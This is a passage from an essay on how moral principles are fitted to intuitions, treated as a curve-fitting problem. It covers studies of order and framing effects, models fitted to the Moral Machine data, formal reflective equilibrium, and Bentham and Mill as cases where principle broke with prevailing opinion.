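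Powers lists four ways in which overfitting harms a moral model:

- It encourages ad hoc additions, and a model that philosophers can always amend earns little credit for matching the latest case.
- It can fit anything, so it suggests connections that do not exist, like a curve drawn through random points.
- It predicts new cases badly.
- It hides bad data, as Williamson also warns.

As a remedy, Powers would revise a model mainly in response to cases that a simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation. She takes the idea from epistemology, where *Gettier cases* describe people who have a justified true belief but seem to lack knowledge because they are right by luck. Her students can invent new ones in five minutes, which suggests that a common rule generates them. The rule "harm one to save many" likewise generates the switch and footbridge cases. Powers doubts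 that it generates the Tractor cases without some addition, so a model that gets them wrong might not need revising, although a moral law would still have to get them right.

Philosophers who followed this advice would have added fewer clauses to their principles, but it is hard to apply. The recipe arguably covers the Tractor cases, since one person dies and five live in those too, and Powers offers no test for when a recipe has become too complicated. She also chooses cases by how simple they are to generate, but people's judgments about a simple case can still be unreliable.

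### The defence of the extra clauses

Only people who think we may sometimes, but not always, harm one person to save more need these clauses. According to Metapsychology's review of Kamm's *The Trolley Problem Mysteries*, she presents the trolley problem as a challenge for non-consequentialists who believe in a constraint on harming innocent people for the greater good. These non-consequentialists need a principle with clauses to explain where the constraint applies.

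Kamm (2024) also says, in the published text of her Tanner Lectures, that the trolley problem covers all cases with a similar structure, whether or not they involve trolleys. She asks, for example, whether we may redirect a flood or an unmanned missile from a large city towards a country town. If the clauses of a principle developed from trolley cases also give convincing answers about floods, they have passed a test on new data. In *The Trolley Problem Mysteries on Trial* (2016), her reply to commentators on the lectures, Kamm discusses the roles of cases and theory in explaining a moral issue and describes variations on her principle.

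On this view, the two Tractor cases seem to be better evidence than Powers allows. They differ only in whether hitting the person helps to stop the tractor. If people judge them differently, that suggests it matters whether the harm is needed. This would support a clause that philosophers already had, so the cases, though elaborate, would not call for an elaborate principle.

The defence is weaker for the loop case. The verdict that diverting the trolley is permissible there forces an exception to the clause that the Tractor pair supports, and the main argument for it is that a little extra track seems irrelevant. A defender of double effect can answer that the track matters because it makes the one person's body the means of stopping the trolley. People's reactions to the loop case also depend on which case they have just read. In a 2012 experiment by Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues, 34% of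 participants who had first read the switch case denied that diverting the trolley in the loop case was permissible, compared with 56% of those who had first read the footbridge case.

### Choosing curves by eye

Philosophers rely on intuition to judge whether a new clause improves a principle enough to justify the added complexity. The closest experimental evidence about this skill comes from a study of curve fitting. In *Simplicity and Goodness-of-Fit in Explanation*, Johnson, Jin and Keil (2014) showed 75 people 16 scatterplots of invented data about minerals. For each plot, participants chose among the best-fitting straight line and the best curves of degree 2, 3 and 4. By two standard criteria, including Akaike's, degree 2 was the right choice for half of the plots and degree 3 for the other half, so perfect choices would have averaged 2.5. Participants averaged 2.72, which was too high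 by about a third of a standard deviation. They overfitted the plots for which degree 2 was right, choosing 2.59 on average, and slightly underfitted the others, choosing 2.85. Asking them which curve would best predict a new sample made no difference.

The second experiment kept the same curves but altered the points so that simpler curves fitted very slightly better. The straight line was now both the simplest and the closest fit, yet 65 people chose curves with an average degree of 2.12. This was lower than in the first experiment, so people respond to the data, but it was still well above the straight line's degree of 1.

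The third experiment suggests why. In it, 113 people rated how closely each of these curves fitted its points, and 40 others rated how complex the curves looked without the points. The straight lines got the lowest ratings for fit, although they fitted best. Among curves that fitted equally well, those that looked more complex tended to get higher ratings for fit. Johnson and colleagues conclude that people use complexity as a sign of good fit.

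If the same illusion affects moral principles, a principle with four clauses may seem to match our verdicts better than it does. This is a guess, since no participants judged principles. The paper also cites research that suggests the opposite tendency. People who draw their own curves tend to underfit, and in a study of medical explanations, 40% of participants preferred a simple explanation even when it was ten times less likely than a complex one. People may overfit when choosing among finished curves and underfit when drawing their own.

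### Order effects among philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and found order effects of similar size in all three. Among the philosophers, 73% of those who read a footbridge-type case before a switch-type case rated the two as morally equal, compared with 54% of those who read them in the opposite order (Schwitzgebel 2015). Philosophers who had read the footbridge type first were also less likely to endorse the Doctrine of Double Effect later (46% compared with 62%). The philosophers seemed to be adjusting the principle to fit verdicts that depended on the order of the cases.

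In a larger 2015 study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated the switch case and one of two others. In Push, someone shoves a hiker into the path of a runaway boxcar, and in Drop, someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Ratings ran from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The last column gives the effect size d, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings.

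| Case | Average rating when read first | Average rating when read second | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

People who had just condemned a push or a drop tended to judge the switch more harshly. Philosophers were no less affected than other academics. The researchers told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order of the cases influenced them just as much. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise in it, or said they had a stable opinion. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally when the switch came first and 56% did when it came second, compared with 42%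 and 52% of the other philosophers, though chance could explain the difference between the groups.

The 2012 finding that order affected philosophers' support for double effect did not reappear. Support was 59% when the switch case came first and 62% when it came second, so the evidence that order changes philosophers' principles is much weaker than the evidence that it changes their verdicts. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, says that later studies have confirmed the effects on philosophers' verdicts.

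The philosopher Regina Rini finds these results puzzling. Peter Singer has written for decades about whether we must save distant children, so if someone asked him, he would remember his answer. Philosophers who know the trolley problem should likewise remember theirs, whatever the order of the questions. Rini suggests that many of them had never settled on a view. This would do no harm if they also avoided building theories on these verdicts. The 2015 study tried to test her suggestion by asking participants whether their opinions were stable, but Rini replies that people may be reluctant to call their professional opinions unstable. Schwitzgebel expects that people who have published many articles on trolley cases, such as Kamm, would give steady answers, though he has no data on them.

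Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood object that reading one case may teach people something relevant to the next, which would make it reasonable for their judgments to change. Schwitzgebel thinks experts are unlikely to learn much from a boxcar story in under a minute. Horne and Livengood also point out that perception shows order effects, and nobody concludes that we should stop trusting our eyes. Schwitzgebel agrees that the size and frequency of the effects are what matter. In his studies with Cushman, the order of the cases typically moved opinion by 10 to 20 percentage points.

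These results count against choosing cases by their simplicity. The switch case is the simplest trolley case and the starting point for the literature, but verdicts on it shifted more than three times as much as verdicts on Push.

### How much do framing effects matter?

A *framing effect* occurs when people judge the same options differently because the wording differs. In the best-known example, from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme saves 200 for certain, while the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the people who read this version, 72% preferred the certain programme. When people read instead that 400 would die under that programme, only 22% preferred it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found a similar effect in philosophers. When the wording was about deaths, 79%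 chose the risky option, compared with 32% when it was about lives saved.

Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, accepts that framing effects exist but argues that they are too small to discredit moral intuition. In one experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man lies about a defect in a car he is selling. When participants read first about a buyer who was a stranger and then about one who was a friend, 88% thought it worse to deceive the friend. In the opposite order, 66% did. Subtracting one percentage from the other, she infers that the order decided the answer for 22% of people. The average across the studies she collected that found an effect was about 20%, so roughly 80% of verdicts would have been the same either way. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, whose argument against intuition she is answering, had suggested that a belief is unjustified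 if its chance of being wrong is as high as 45%. She thinks 80% reliability is probably good enough for a belief we are willing to revise.

Demaree-Cotton's figure can overstate or understate how often framing leads people to wrong verdicts. A verdict that would change with the frame is wrong in only one of the two frames, so if both are equally common, framing that affects 20% of verdicts makes only 10% of all verdicts wrong. But subtracting one group's approval rate from another's gives only the smallest possible share of people whose verdicts depend on the frame. If 70% approve under one description and 50% under another, perhaps 20% of people would switch from approval to disapproval, or perhaps 50% would switch that way and 30% the other way, for a total of 80%. Comparing separate groups cannot distinguish these possibilities. People may also face several frames at once. If five independent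 frames each had a 20% chance of deciding a verdict, at least one would do so 67% of the time. Demaree-Cotton considers this last objection and replies that nobody had yet studied how frames combine.

McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, criticize her method and her selection of studies. They pooled 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants in total. The experiments compared descriptions that stress good outcomes with ones that stress bad outcomes. When separate groups saw the two descriptions, the average effect was d = 0.50. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing, probably because journals had not published them, and adjusting for this reduced the estimate to 0.22.

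If opinion is about evenly divided and follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.50 would move approval from about 40% to 60%, and an effect of 0.22 from about 46% to 54%. The first shift matches Demaree-Cotton's 20%, and the second is less than half of it. McDonald and colleagues nevertheless conclude that intuitions are less reliable than she suggests. They and Demaree-Cotton disagree less about the size of the effect than about how much error is acceptable in a belief that has no further support. McDonald and colleagues say this depends on the stakes, because moral mistakes can end friendships and divide societies.

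The two reviews also differ in which effects they count. Demaree-Cotton leaves out the disease problem because it asks people to choose a programme, not to say what is morally right. About 85% of the effects that McDonald and colleagues pooled come from that problem or variations on it, so their average is good evidence about that kind of case but much weaker evidence about cases involving promises or trolleys.

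To find out who changes their mind, researchers have to show the same person both versions of a case. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and concluded that the results strengthened the argument against the reliability of moral judgments.

### Random noise and shared bias

Asking the same person the same question twice is the most direct way to measure noise. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* cites work by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which people did not always repeat their verdicts on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Suppose a person has the same chance e of misjudging a yes-or-no case on each of two occasions, and the errors are independent. The chance that the two answers differ is

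2e(1 − e)

When the error rate e is 10%, people contradict themselves 18% of the time. A researcher who observes that rate of contradiction can infer that noise alone produces an error rate of 10%, which is close to the rate at which the two rules about promises were equally probable.

Order and framing effects can be either noise or shared bias. Errors partly cancel in the average if some people read the footbridge case first and others the switch, but if most teachers begin with the switch, the whole profession's verdicts shift in the same direction. In the 2015 study, only 24% of people who read the switch first rated it and Push as equal, compared with 45% of those who read Push first. Philosophers who all learned the cases with the switch first would see a sharper contrast, and would be more willing to add a clause to their theory to explain it.

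The difference between Push and Drop is a clearer sign of shared bias. Double effect treats the two cases alike, because both use a person's body to stop the boxcar. Yet the average rating was 5.3 for Push, 4.5 for Drop and 3.7 for the switch, so about half of the gap between Push and the switch disappears when a lever replaces pushing by hand. Either physical contact matters morally or it distorts judgments about the footbridge case, and asking more people would not tell us which. Contact also seems to have influenced which principles people accepted. Among non-philosophers, 60% of those who had read Push endorsed double effect, against 50% of those who had read Drop, although the doctrine doesn't mention contact. Apparently they were using a principle about means and side effects to explain a reaction that was partly due to contact. The difference among philosophers was in the same direction,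 63% to 57%, but could be due to chance.

This is better evidence of a distorting shortcut than philosophers usually have. Williamson asks anyone who blames a verdict on a shortcut to identify the shortcut, give independent evidence that people use it, and show that it produces the verdict. An aversion to physical contact partly meets these demands in the footbridge case, but it explains only half of the gap.

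*Scope insensitivity*, the tendency to react in much the same way to very different numbers, is also a shared bias. In a survey from the early 1990s by William Desvousges and colleagues, people offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People notice such differences in number more easily when they judge the options side by side. The way of asking can also affect judgments about trolley-like dilemmas. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues report six studies with 719 participants, which found that which of two actions people judge more moral can reverse depending on whether they evaluate the actions separately or together and on how they give their answers.

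### Why stable verdicts can still be wrong

If someone calls an act permissible under one description and wrong under another, and the descriptions don't differ in any morally relevant way, at least one verdict is mistaken, even if we don't know which. This argument requires both descriptions to present the same case. David Mandel suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make their choices in the disease problem reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation because the effect changed when people read a second scenario whose wording worked the same way. Demaree-Cotton makes a point similar to Mandel's about experiments that replace "Jim" with "you", since people know more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's.

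Stable judgments are not necessarily accurate. If someone judges 100 cases twice and makes random errors 10% of the time, the two sets of answers will differ on about 18 cases, and about 10 verdicts in each set will be wrong. If a prejudice also reverses the person's underlying view of 20 cases, about 26 verdicts in each set will be wrong. The two sets will still differ on about 18 cases, so repeating the questions cannot detect the prejudice.

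Moral judgments can be unreliable even when the order of the cases barely affects them. In an experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello that Demaree-Cotton cites, 94% of participants found it acceptable to turn the trolley when they read the switch case first, and 78% when they read it second. For pushing the man off the footbridge, the figures were 46% and 48%. Order made almost no difference to the footbridge judgments, but participants were split nearly in half, so if there is a right answer, about half of them got it wrong.

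## Models fitted to large collections of moral judgments

Psychologists usually ask a few hundred or a few thousand people about a handful of trolley cases. There is now a much larger collection, in which millions of people judged millions of different cases, and researchers have fitted moral principles to it statistically. They can also hide some of the verdicts and see how well a fitted principle predicts them, which Powers doubts that ethicists can do. Success shows that the principle describes people's judgments, but it does not show that the judgments are right.

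### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions through a website designed as a game. Each dilemma shows a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Each group has one to five members, drawn from 20 kinds of character, including girls, old men, doctors, criminals, homeless people, dogs and cats. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer.

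Visitors judged 13 dilemmas in a session. An algorithm built 12 of these around six contrasts between the groups: sex, age, fitness, social status, species and number. It also randomly varied which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The remaining dilemma was entirely random. The collection comes close to what Powers recommends, because a simple procedure generated the cases and nobody picked them to refute a theory.

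The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. Visitors also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, though less strongly. Almost half a million of them answered questions about their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion, and none of these characteristics reversed any preference. Differences between countries were larger. In a group of mostly Asian and Islamic countries, the preference for the young was much weaker.

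Over 2.3 million people took part, but they were self-selected. Awad and colleagues say the sample is probably close to the internet-connected public interested in driverless cars, and they warn policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of what societies want. One of the strongest patterns, a preference for sparing the young, conflicts with rules for automated driving that a German ethics commission had already issued in 2017. Those rules prohibit any distinction based on personal features such as age. The participants' decisions show that this prohibition is unpopular, but a supporter of it could regard the preference as a prejudice that millions of people share.

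### Weights on a few features

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, fitted simple principles to some of these decisions. They described each outcome by 18 features, such as how many of the people saved are young, old or doctors. A person's moral principles are the weights that person puts on the features, and the value of an outcome is the weighted sum. If U is the value of swerving minus the value of staying on course, then

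probability of choosing to swerve = 1/(1 + e^(−U))

When U is 0, the person is equally likely to choose either outcome. The probability of swerving is 73% when U is 1 and 95% when U is 3. The formula combines a moral theory with an account of error, as Hanson recommends. It assumes that people depart from their own principles mostly in close cases.

Kim and colleagues wanted to predict each person's last five decisions in a session from the first eight, which are far too few to determine 18 weights. They therefore used a *hierarchical model*, which treats each person's weights as scattered around the average weights of a group and estimates the individual weights and group averages together. The group average works as a prior for each member, and it comes from the data rather than from a philosopher's preferences.

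They compared this model with three simpler ones, using samples of between 4 and 128 people. Weights on features predicted judgments better than separate weights on each character, because what the model learned from judgments about girls helped it predict judgments about boys. The hierarchical model improved steadily as the sample grew, but a model that fitted each person in isolation did not improve. The drawback of using the group to estimate each person's weights is that any prejudice common to its members becomes part of the prior for everyone in it.

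People also took longer to decide when the model predicted that they were about equally likely to swerve or stay. Rawls advised setting aside verdicts that people reach hesitantly, and response times might help identify those verdicts.

### Finding the terms that a simple model lacks

In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, the psychologists Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) examined how much people's verdicts depend on details that simple principles omit. They used about 12.5 million decisions about which of two groups of pedestrians an empty car should spare, fitting each model to 80% of the data and testing it on the rest. A model that gave every character equal weight, animals included, predicted 57.1% of the test decisions, little better than chance. Allowing humans and animals to have different weights raised this to 63.0%. A neural network with no moral principles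 built in reached 77.4%.

With samples the size of a large laboratory experiment, simple models predicted better than the network, which overtook them only at around 100,000 decisions. This is the trade-off between bias and variance again, and a philosopher with a few dozen cases has far less data than the network needed to outperform the simple models.

A larger study, *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), used the network to improve a simple model. In a large data set, the cases a model gets most wrong tend to be the noisiest, which makes them less useful for improving it.

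The largest gap between the simple model and the data came from a dilemma in which a car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and could swerve into a dog and three cats. More than 99% of the 649 people who judged it apparently chose to kill the humans. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% did so. The first figure was almost certainly an error in the data, but someone who trusted it would have added an exception to the model to fit it.

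Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the simple model with the network's predictions instead of with the raw verdicts. The network was trained on millions of related dilemmas, so the freak result had little effect on its prediction that 17% would kill the humans. This method works only when the network's error is smaller than the noise in the verdicts, which again requires a lot of data. After each comparison, the researchers looked for a pattern in the simple model's largest errors, added a term for it and fitted the model again.

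| Model | What it takes into account | Hidden decisions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Two principles | Penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 63.0% |
| Character values | A value for each of the 20 characters | 71.9% |
| Hybrid | Both of the above | 75.6% |
| Hybrid with six contrasts | Also whether the choice is between humans and animals, young and old, more and fewer, male and female, fit and fat, or high and low status | 76.0% |
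| Further contrasts | Also pregnant women or doctors against other people, and finer divisions by age | 76.4% |
| Pairs of conditions | Also terms for two conditions holding together | 76.4% |
| Triples of conditions | Also terms for three conditions holding together | 76.8% |
| Neural network | Whatever it finds in the full description | 76.8% |

The hybrid has only 22 adjustable numbers, yet it comes within 1.2 percentage points of a network with more than 3,000. Adding up values and subtracting two penalties therefore captures most of what is predictable about these verdicts. But an average can hide large errors. When the car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and a cat is crossing legally, the simple model in the earlier study predicted that 41% of people would save the woman, but 78% did. The model added the penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing, and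 the total outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. People seem to treat a choice between a human and an animal as a special case in which those penalties matter much less.

Akaike's criterion was not useful for deciding when to stop adding terms. The network scored better on it than the hybrid did, because with millions of decisions even a slight improvement in fit far outweighs the penalty of two points per parameter.

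A list of the most popular choice in each dilemma matches 80.4% of the decisions. It is the same kind of theory as the bare list of verdicts about promises, and nobody tested it on hidden data. But no principle that gives everyone the same verdict on a dilemma could match more of these decisions, because the list already contains the most popular choice in each one. In the remaining 19.6% of decisions, some people went against the majority because they have different values, and others made a slip. These two groups can't be told apart in the data, because there are about 26 million possible dilemmas and hardly anyone judged the same one twice.

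### Discovery or bias?

The researchers chose the new terms after seeing where the model failed, and the dilemmas allowed more than 11,000 three-way combinations, so the risk of overfitting was serious. To guard against it, they recorded predictions in advance and tested three of the added patterns on about 2,000 new participants.

- *Criminals.* The model had needed an exception to its rule favouring humans over animals. In the new experiment, people saved criminals from a car less often than other humans when the alternative was to save a dog, by between 11% and 28%.
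- *Children crossing illegally.* People penalized a group less for crossing illegally if it consisted only of children than if an adult was with them. Three of the four effects that the researchers predicted appeared, as did seven of eight predicted absences of an effect.
- *Benefit of the doubt.* When there was no crossing signal, people treated a woman or an athlete in the car's path as halfway between a legal and an illegal pedestrian. They treated a man or a large person almost as if he or she were crossing illegally. All eight predictions succeeded.

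These patterns are real features of people's judgments, and a theory without them underfits the data. That doesn't settle whether a moral theory should include them. The term for children resembles a distinction the law already makes, because children may not understand that they are doing wrong. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the last pattern comes from motivated reasoning, in which people first decide whom they want to save and then judge who was at fault. If so, including that pattern improves the fit by describing a bias more accurately. Both terms improved prediction and held up in a new experiment, so the statistics alone give no reason to accept one and reject the other.

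### Larger networks and language models

More flexible models have not raised the accuracy much. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on Moral Machine decisions. It has about 104,000 adjustable numbers and correctly predicted 77.1% of decisions on scenarios outside its training data. Smaller and larger versions scored between 76.5% and 77.5%. The comparison with Agrawal and colleagues' results is rough because the two studies used different sets of decisions, but it suggests that the remaining errors come mostly from noise and disagreement among respondents.

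In the trained network, the presence of a pregnant woman raised the probability of saving a group by about 12 percentage points, and that of a criminal lowered it by about 10. Goel and colleagues trace much of the difference in how the network treats criminals and law-abiding people to one part of the network, and suggest that engineers could correct the bias there. Someone would first have to decide that the low value placed on criminals is a bias and the high value placed on pregnant women is not.

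Accuracy can be much higher than these figures when a single model summarizes everyone's opinions. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors and reports an accuracy of 98.2% for choices between two alternatives, falling to 95.1% for choices among ten. This accuracy measures how well the summary model reproduces the collective choice of models fitted to individual voters, so it can be nearly perfect even if the summary model is wrong about a large minority of voters.

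Muhammad Shahrul Zaim bin Ahmad and Kazuhiro Takemoto also put the dilemmas to 52 general language models, in a 2025 study that Goel and colleagues cite. They found that larger models agreed more closely with overall human preferences. This is only weak evidence that the preferences are correct, because language models learn from human writing and may have picked up the preferences there.

### Learning a moral theory from a few noisy examples

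Children face the fitting problem without millions of data points. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, proposed a way in which they could solve it and tested the proposal in simulations. In their model, person i chooses between outcomes according to

Uᵢ = (1 − c)Rᵢ + c Σ aᵢⱼRⱼ

Here Rᵢ is i's own welfare, Rⱼ is the welfare of another person j, c is how much i cares about others in general, and aᵢⱼ is the weight i puts on j in particular. Learning all these weights separately would be hopeless. A society of 20 people has 380 of them, and they reveal nothing about how to treat a stranger. The model therefore derives each weight from general principles:

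aᵢⱼ = bᵢⱼ + Σ wₚfₚ(i, j)

Each fₚ is 1 if i and j have a certain relationship, and 0 otherwise. The five relationships are being family, belonging to the same group, having helped each other, belonging to the same wider circle of cooperators, and both being people. Each person has six weights, one for each relationship and one for themselves, and these apply to anyone the person might meet. The remaining term, bᵢⱼ, is a special attachment to one individual that no principle explains.

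A simulated child watched up to 2,000 choices by the 20 members of a society with two groups. The choices were noisy, each was different, and most came from the child's own family and group. Like the model of Kim and colleagues, which grew out of this work, the child assumed that members of a group have similar weights. It quickly learned the principles of its family and group but remained very uncertain about those of the other group, whose members it seldom saw.

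Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues then had the child choose its own principles, with the aims of matching the principles of the people it valued and making its principles consistent with its attachments. They compare the second aim to reflective equilibrium. Suppose a father who places little value on gay people learns that his son is gay. His love for his son is now a data point far from his curve. He can give less weight to the distinction between groups and more to people in general, or he can keep his principles and make an exception for his son. In the simulation, the principles change, but Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that real people may make an exception instead.

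A simulated society that had favoured family and group came to favour impartial principles within three generations when a quarter of each generation formed an attachment to somebody chosen at random. The change took about ten generations when people mostly formed attachments to those they already met, and it hardly happened when they did not aim for consistency. The mechanism does not inherently favour better principles, however. A simulated child who came to hate one member of another group gave less weight to people in general, so one bad experience could change a child's principles as easily as one friendship.

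These simulations show that a learner could recover principles from sparse data if it started with the right assumptions, but not that children learn this way. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing those assumptions. A learner with too few built-in principles learns slowly and handles new people badly, while one with too rigid a set cannot represent the moral views people hold.

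### Reflective equilibrium as a calculation

Rawls did not say how many verdicts a simpler theory is worth. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, wrote a computer model of his method that requires an answer. A simulated thinker has *commitments*, which are the sentences the thinker accepts, and a theory, which is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles. The model scores the combination on three aims:

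- *Account* is how closely the theory's implications agree with the current commitments.
- *Systematicity* is how few principles the theory has in relation to how much follows from them.
- *Faithfulness* is how many of the original commitments survive.

The total score is a weighted average of the three. The thinker alternates between choosing the theory that scores best with the current commitments and choosing the commitments that score best with the current theory, and stops when neither changes.

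In one example from Beisbart and colleagues, there are seven sentences, and the thinker starts by accepting five, which we can think of as verdicts. One principle implies four of the verdicts and neither implies nor contradicts the fifth. A rival principle implies the fifth but contradicts two of the others. Beisbart and colleagues weighted account at 0.35, systematicity at 0.55 and faithfulness at 0.10. Their formulas give the following scores for three ways of handling the fifth verdict once the thinker has adopted the first principle.

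| Response to the fifth verdict | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it up | 1 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.998 |
| Keep it without explaining it | 0.980 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 |
| Add it to the theory as another principle | 1 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.989 |

The thinker gives up the verdict. Each response loses the same amount on one aim, so the best one sacrifices the aim with the lowest weight. If faithfulness had the highest weight and systematicity the lowest, the thinker would add the extra principle, as Ross might have done. The complaint that reflective equilibrium is too conservative is therefore true only for some weights, as Beisbart and colleagues point out.

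Their formula for account also squares the number of mismatches, so a second unexplained verdict counts three times as much against a theory as the first. In the earlier Bayesian calculation, with independent errors, every mismatch multiplied the odds by the same factor. A thinker who follows the model therefore gives less weight to a single counterexample, and more to several, than one who follows the Bayesian calculation.

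Beisbart and colleagues proved that the process always ends and never lowers the score. Of 500 runs from random starting commitments, 95% ended at the highest possible score. Of another 500 runs with random weights, 88% did. The process also removed a contradiction from one set of starting commitments. But when the starting commitments fitted the two rival principles equally well, the process ended at one or the other at random, so two people with the same verdicts and weights could end up with incompatible theories. The score also doesn't depend on whether the commitments are true, so a thinker who starts with a consistent set of prejudices may keep them all.

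Later simulations suggest that disagreement is the normal result. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter 2023) modelled communities in which every member was sure to reach an equilibrium. Even with many constraints on how members deliberated, the communities rarely settled on a small number of shared equilibria. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart 2025) introduces a collection of papers on formal versions of the method.

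A Bayesian version would replace these chosen weights with probabilities. But Bayes's theorem covers only how to revise the probability of theories already considered, and someone seeking reflective equilibrium often thinks of a new principle halfway through. Vallinder (2018), in *Bayesian Variations*, argues that a Bayesian account must allow for this growth in awareness, and that the rules of rationality constrain it much less than they constrain ordinary learning from evidence. A philosopher who thinks of an exception only after meeting a counterexample has to assign it a prior probability while already knowing which verdicts it fits.

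## Historical cases in which principle and prevailing opinion conflicted

Someone who starts with a consistent set of prejudices can reach reflective equilibrium without giving up any of them, and whole societies have kept such prejudices for centuries. A few people have broken with the opinion of their time by applying a general principle, and most people now think they were right. Others have acted cruelly because they followed a principle, when ordinary sympathy would have stopped them.

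### Bentham on sex between men

In the 1780s, English law punished sex between men by hanging. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, wrote an essay in about 1785, *Offences Against One's Self*, in which he looked for a justification for this penalty. Louis Crompton, who edited the essay for publication in 1978, calls it the first known argument for reforming England's law on homosexuality. Bentham's principle was that the state should punish an act only if it does harm, and only if the punishment does less harm than the act. He wrote that he had tormented himself for years looking for a reason to punish sex between men so severely and had found none.

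Bentham examined the usual reasons for punishing sex between men. He argued that the act itself hurts nobody when both partners are willing, and that when one is unwilling, the offence is a kind of rape. Montesquieu had claimed that the practice weakened men, but Bentham noted that the Greeks and Romans practised it widely and had a reputation for being stronger and braver than any modern nation. Voltaire feared that it would end the human race if it became widespread. Bentham replied that men need less than a hundredth of their sexual capacity to keep up the population, and that anyone who would burn men for failing to reproduce should roast monks over a slow fire.

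That left disgust, which Bentham shared, or at least wrote as if he did. He called the acts abominations and the taste for them miserable. But he thought that people confuse physical impurity with moral impurity and then want to punish whatever revolts them. In curve-fitting terms, he treated an almost unanimous verdict as a correlated error and named its cause. As evidence of the same cause elsewhere, he noted that King James I hated both Anabaptists and tobacco, and burned an Anabaptist but could only write a book against tobacco. Bentham added that a Protestant who would burn men out of disgust could not consistently condemn the Spanish for burning Moors.

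The principle of utility alone did not settle the matter. Bentham admitted that disgust is painful and that disgusted people enjoy seeing offenders punished, and he counted both as reasons for punishment. He overrode them on the grounds that the disgust rested on prejudice, so argument could reduce it, and that a state that punished people merely because others disliked them would have no clear place to stop. Hanson's minimal morality, which counts disapproval like any other preference, could have supported the hangings if enough people had been willing to pay for them.

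England and Wales legalised private sex between men over 21 in 1967, though dozens of countries still punish it. Most people in Britain now accept Bentham's conclusion about adults, but not everything that follows from his argument. His test was whether both partners were willing, and many of his ancient examples involve boys. Modern law adds an age limit because a child's willingness is not enough. The age limit makes the rule more complicated, but few people would call it overfitting.

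### Animals and women

Bentham applied the same principle to animals in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). The law of his day classed animals as things, and in a passage reprinted as *A Utilitarian View*, he pointed out that it had treated slaves the same way. The French had already recognised that black skin is no reason to leave someone at the mercy of a tormentor, and he thought the number of an animal's legs was no better a reason. He drew the line at whether a being can suffer, not whether it can reason or talk, because a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby.

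He saw nothing wrong with eating animals, however, because he believed that they do not dread the future as we do and that slaughter can be quicker and less painful than a natural death. These are factual claims, so someone who shares his principle but thinks modern farming causes great suffering can reach a different conclusion about meat.

Laws against animal cruelty are now common, but people still raise and kill billions of animals a year in conditions that many critics consider cruel. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Can They Suffer?* (2022) presents Bentham's argument as a choice. Either all suffering deserves equal consideration, or some difference between all humans and all other animals explains why we may make animals suffer but not each other. Philosophers have struggled to find such a difference. Bentham may turn out to be right, but it is too early to count this case as a success for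 principle, unlike his argument about sex between men.

John Stuart Mill's *The Subjection of Women* (1869) is a clearer success. Mill's principle was that the law should not subordinate one sex to the other. At the time, English law gave husbands control of most of their wives' property, and women could not vote for members of Parliament. Defenders of these arrangements appealed to women's nature. Mill answered that nobody could know that nature, because people had only seen women in subjection to men. In curve-fitting terms, his opponents were extrapolating from a single condition. Most countries now accept legal equality as a standard, even where their laws fall short of it.

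### Kant's exception for husbands

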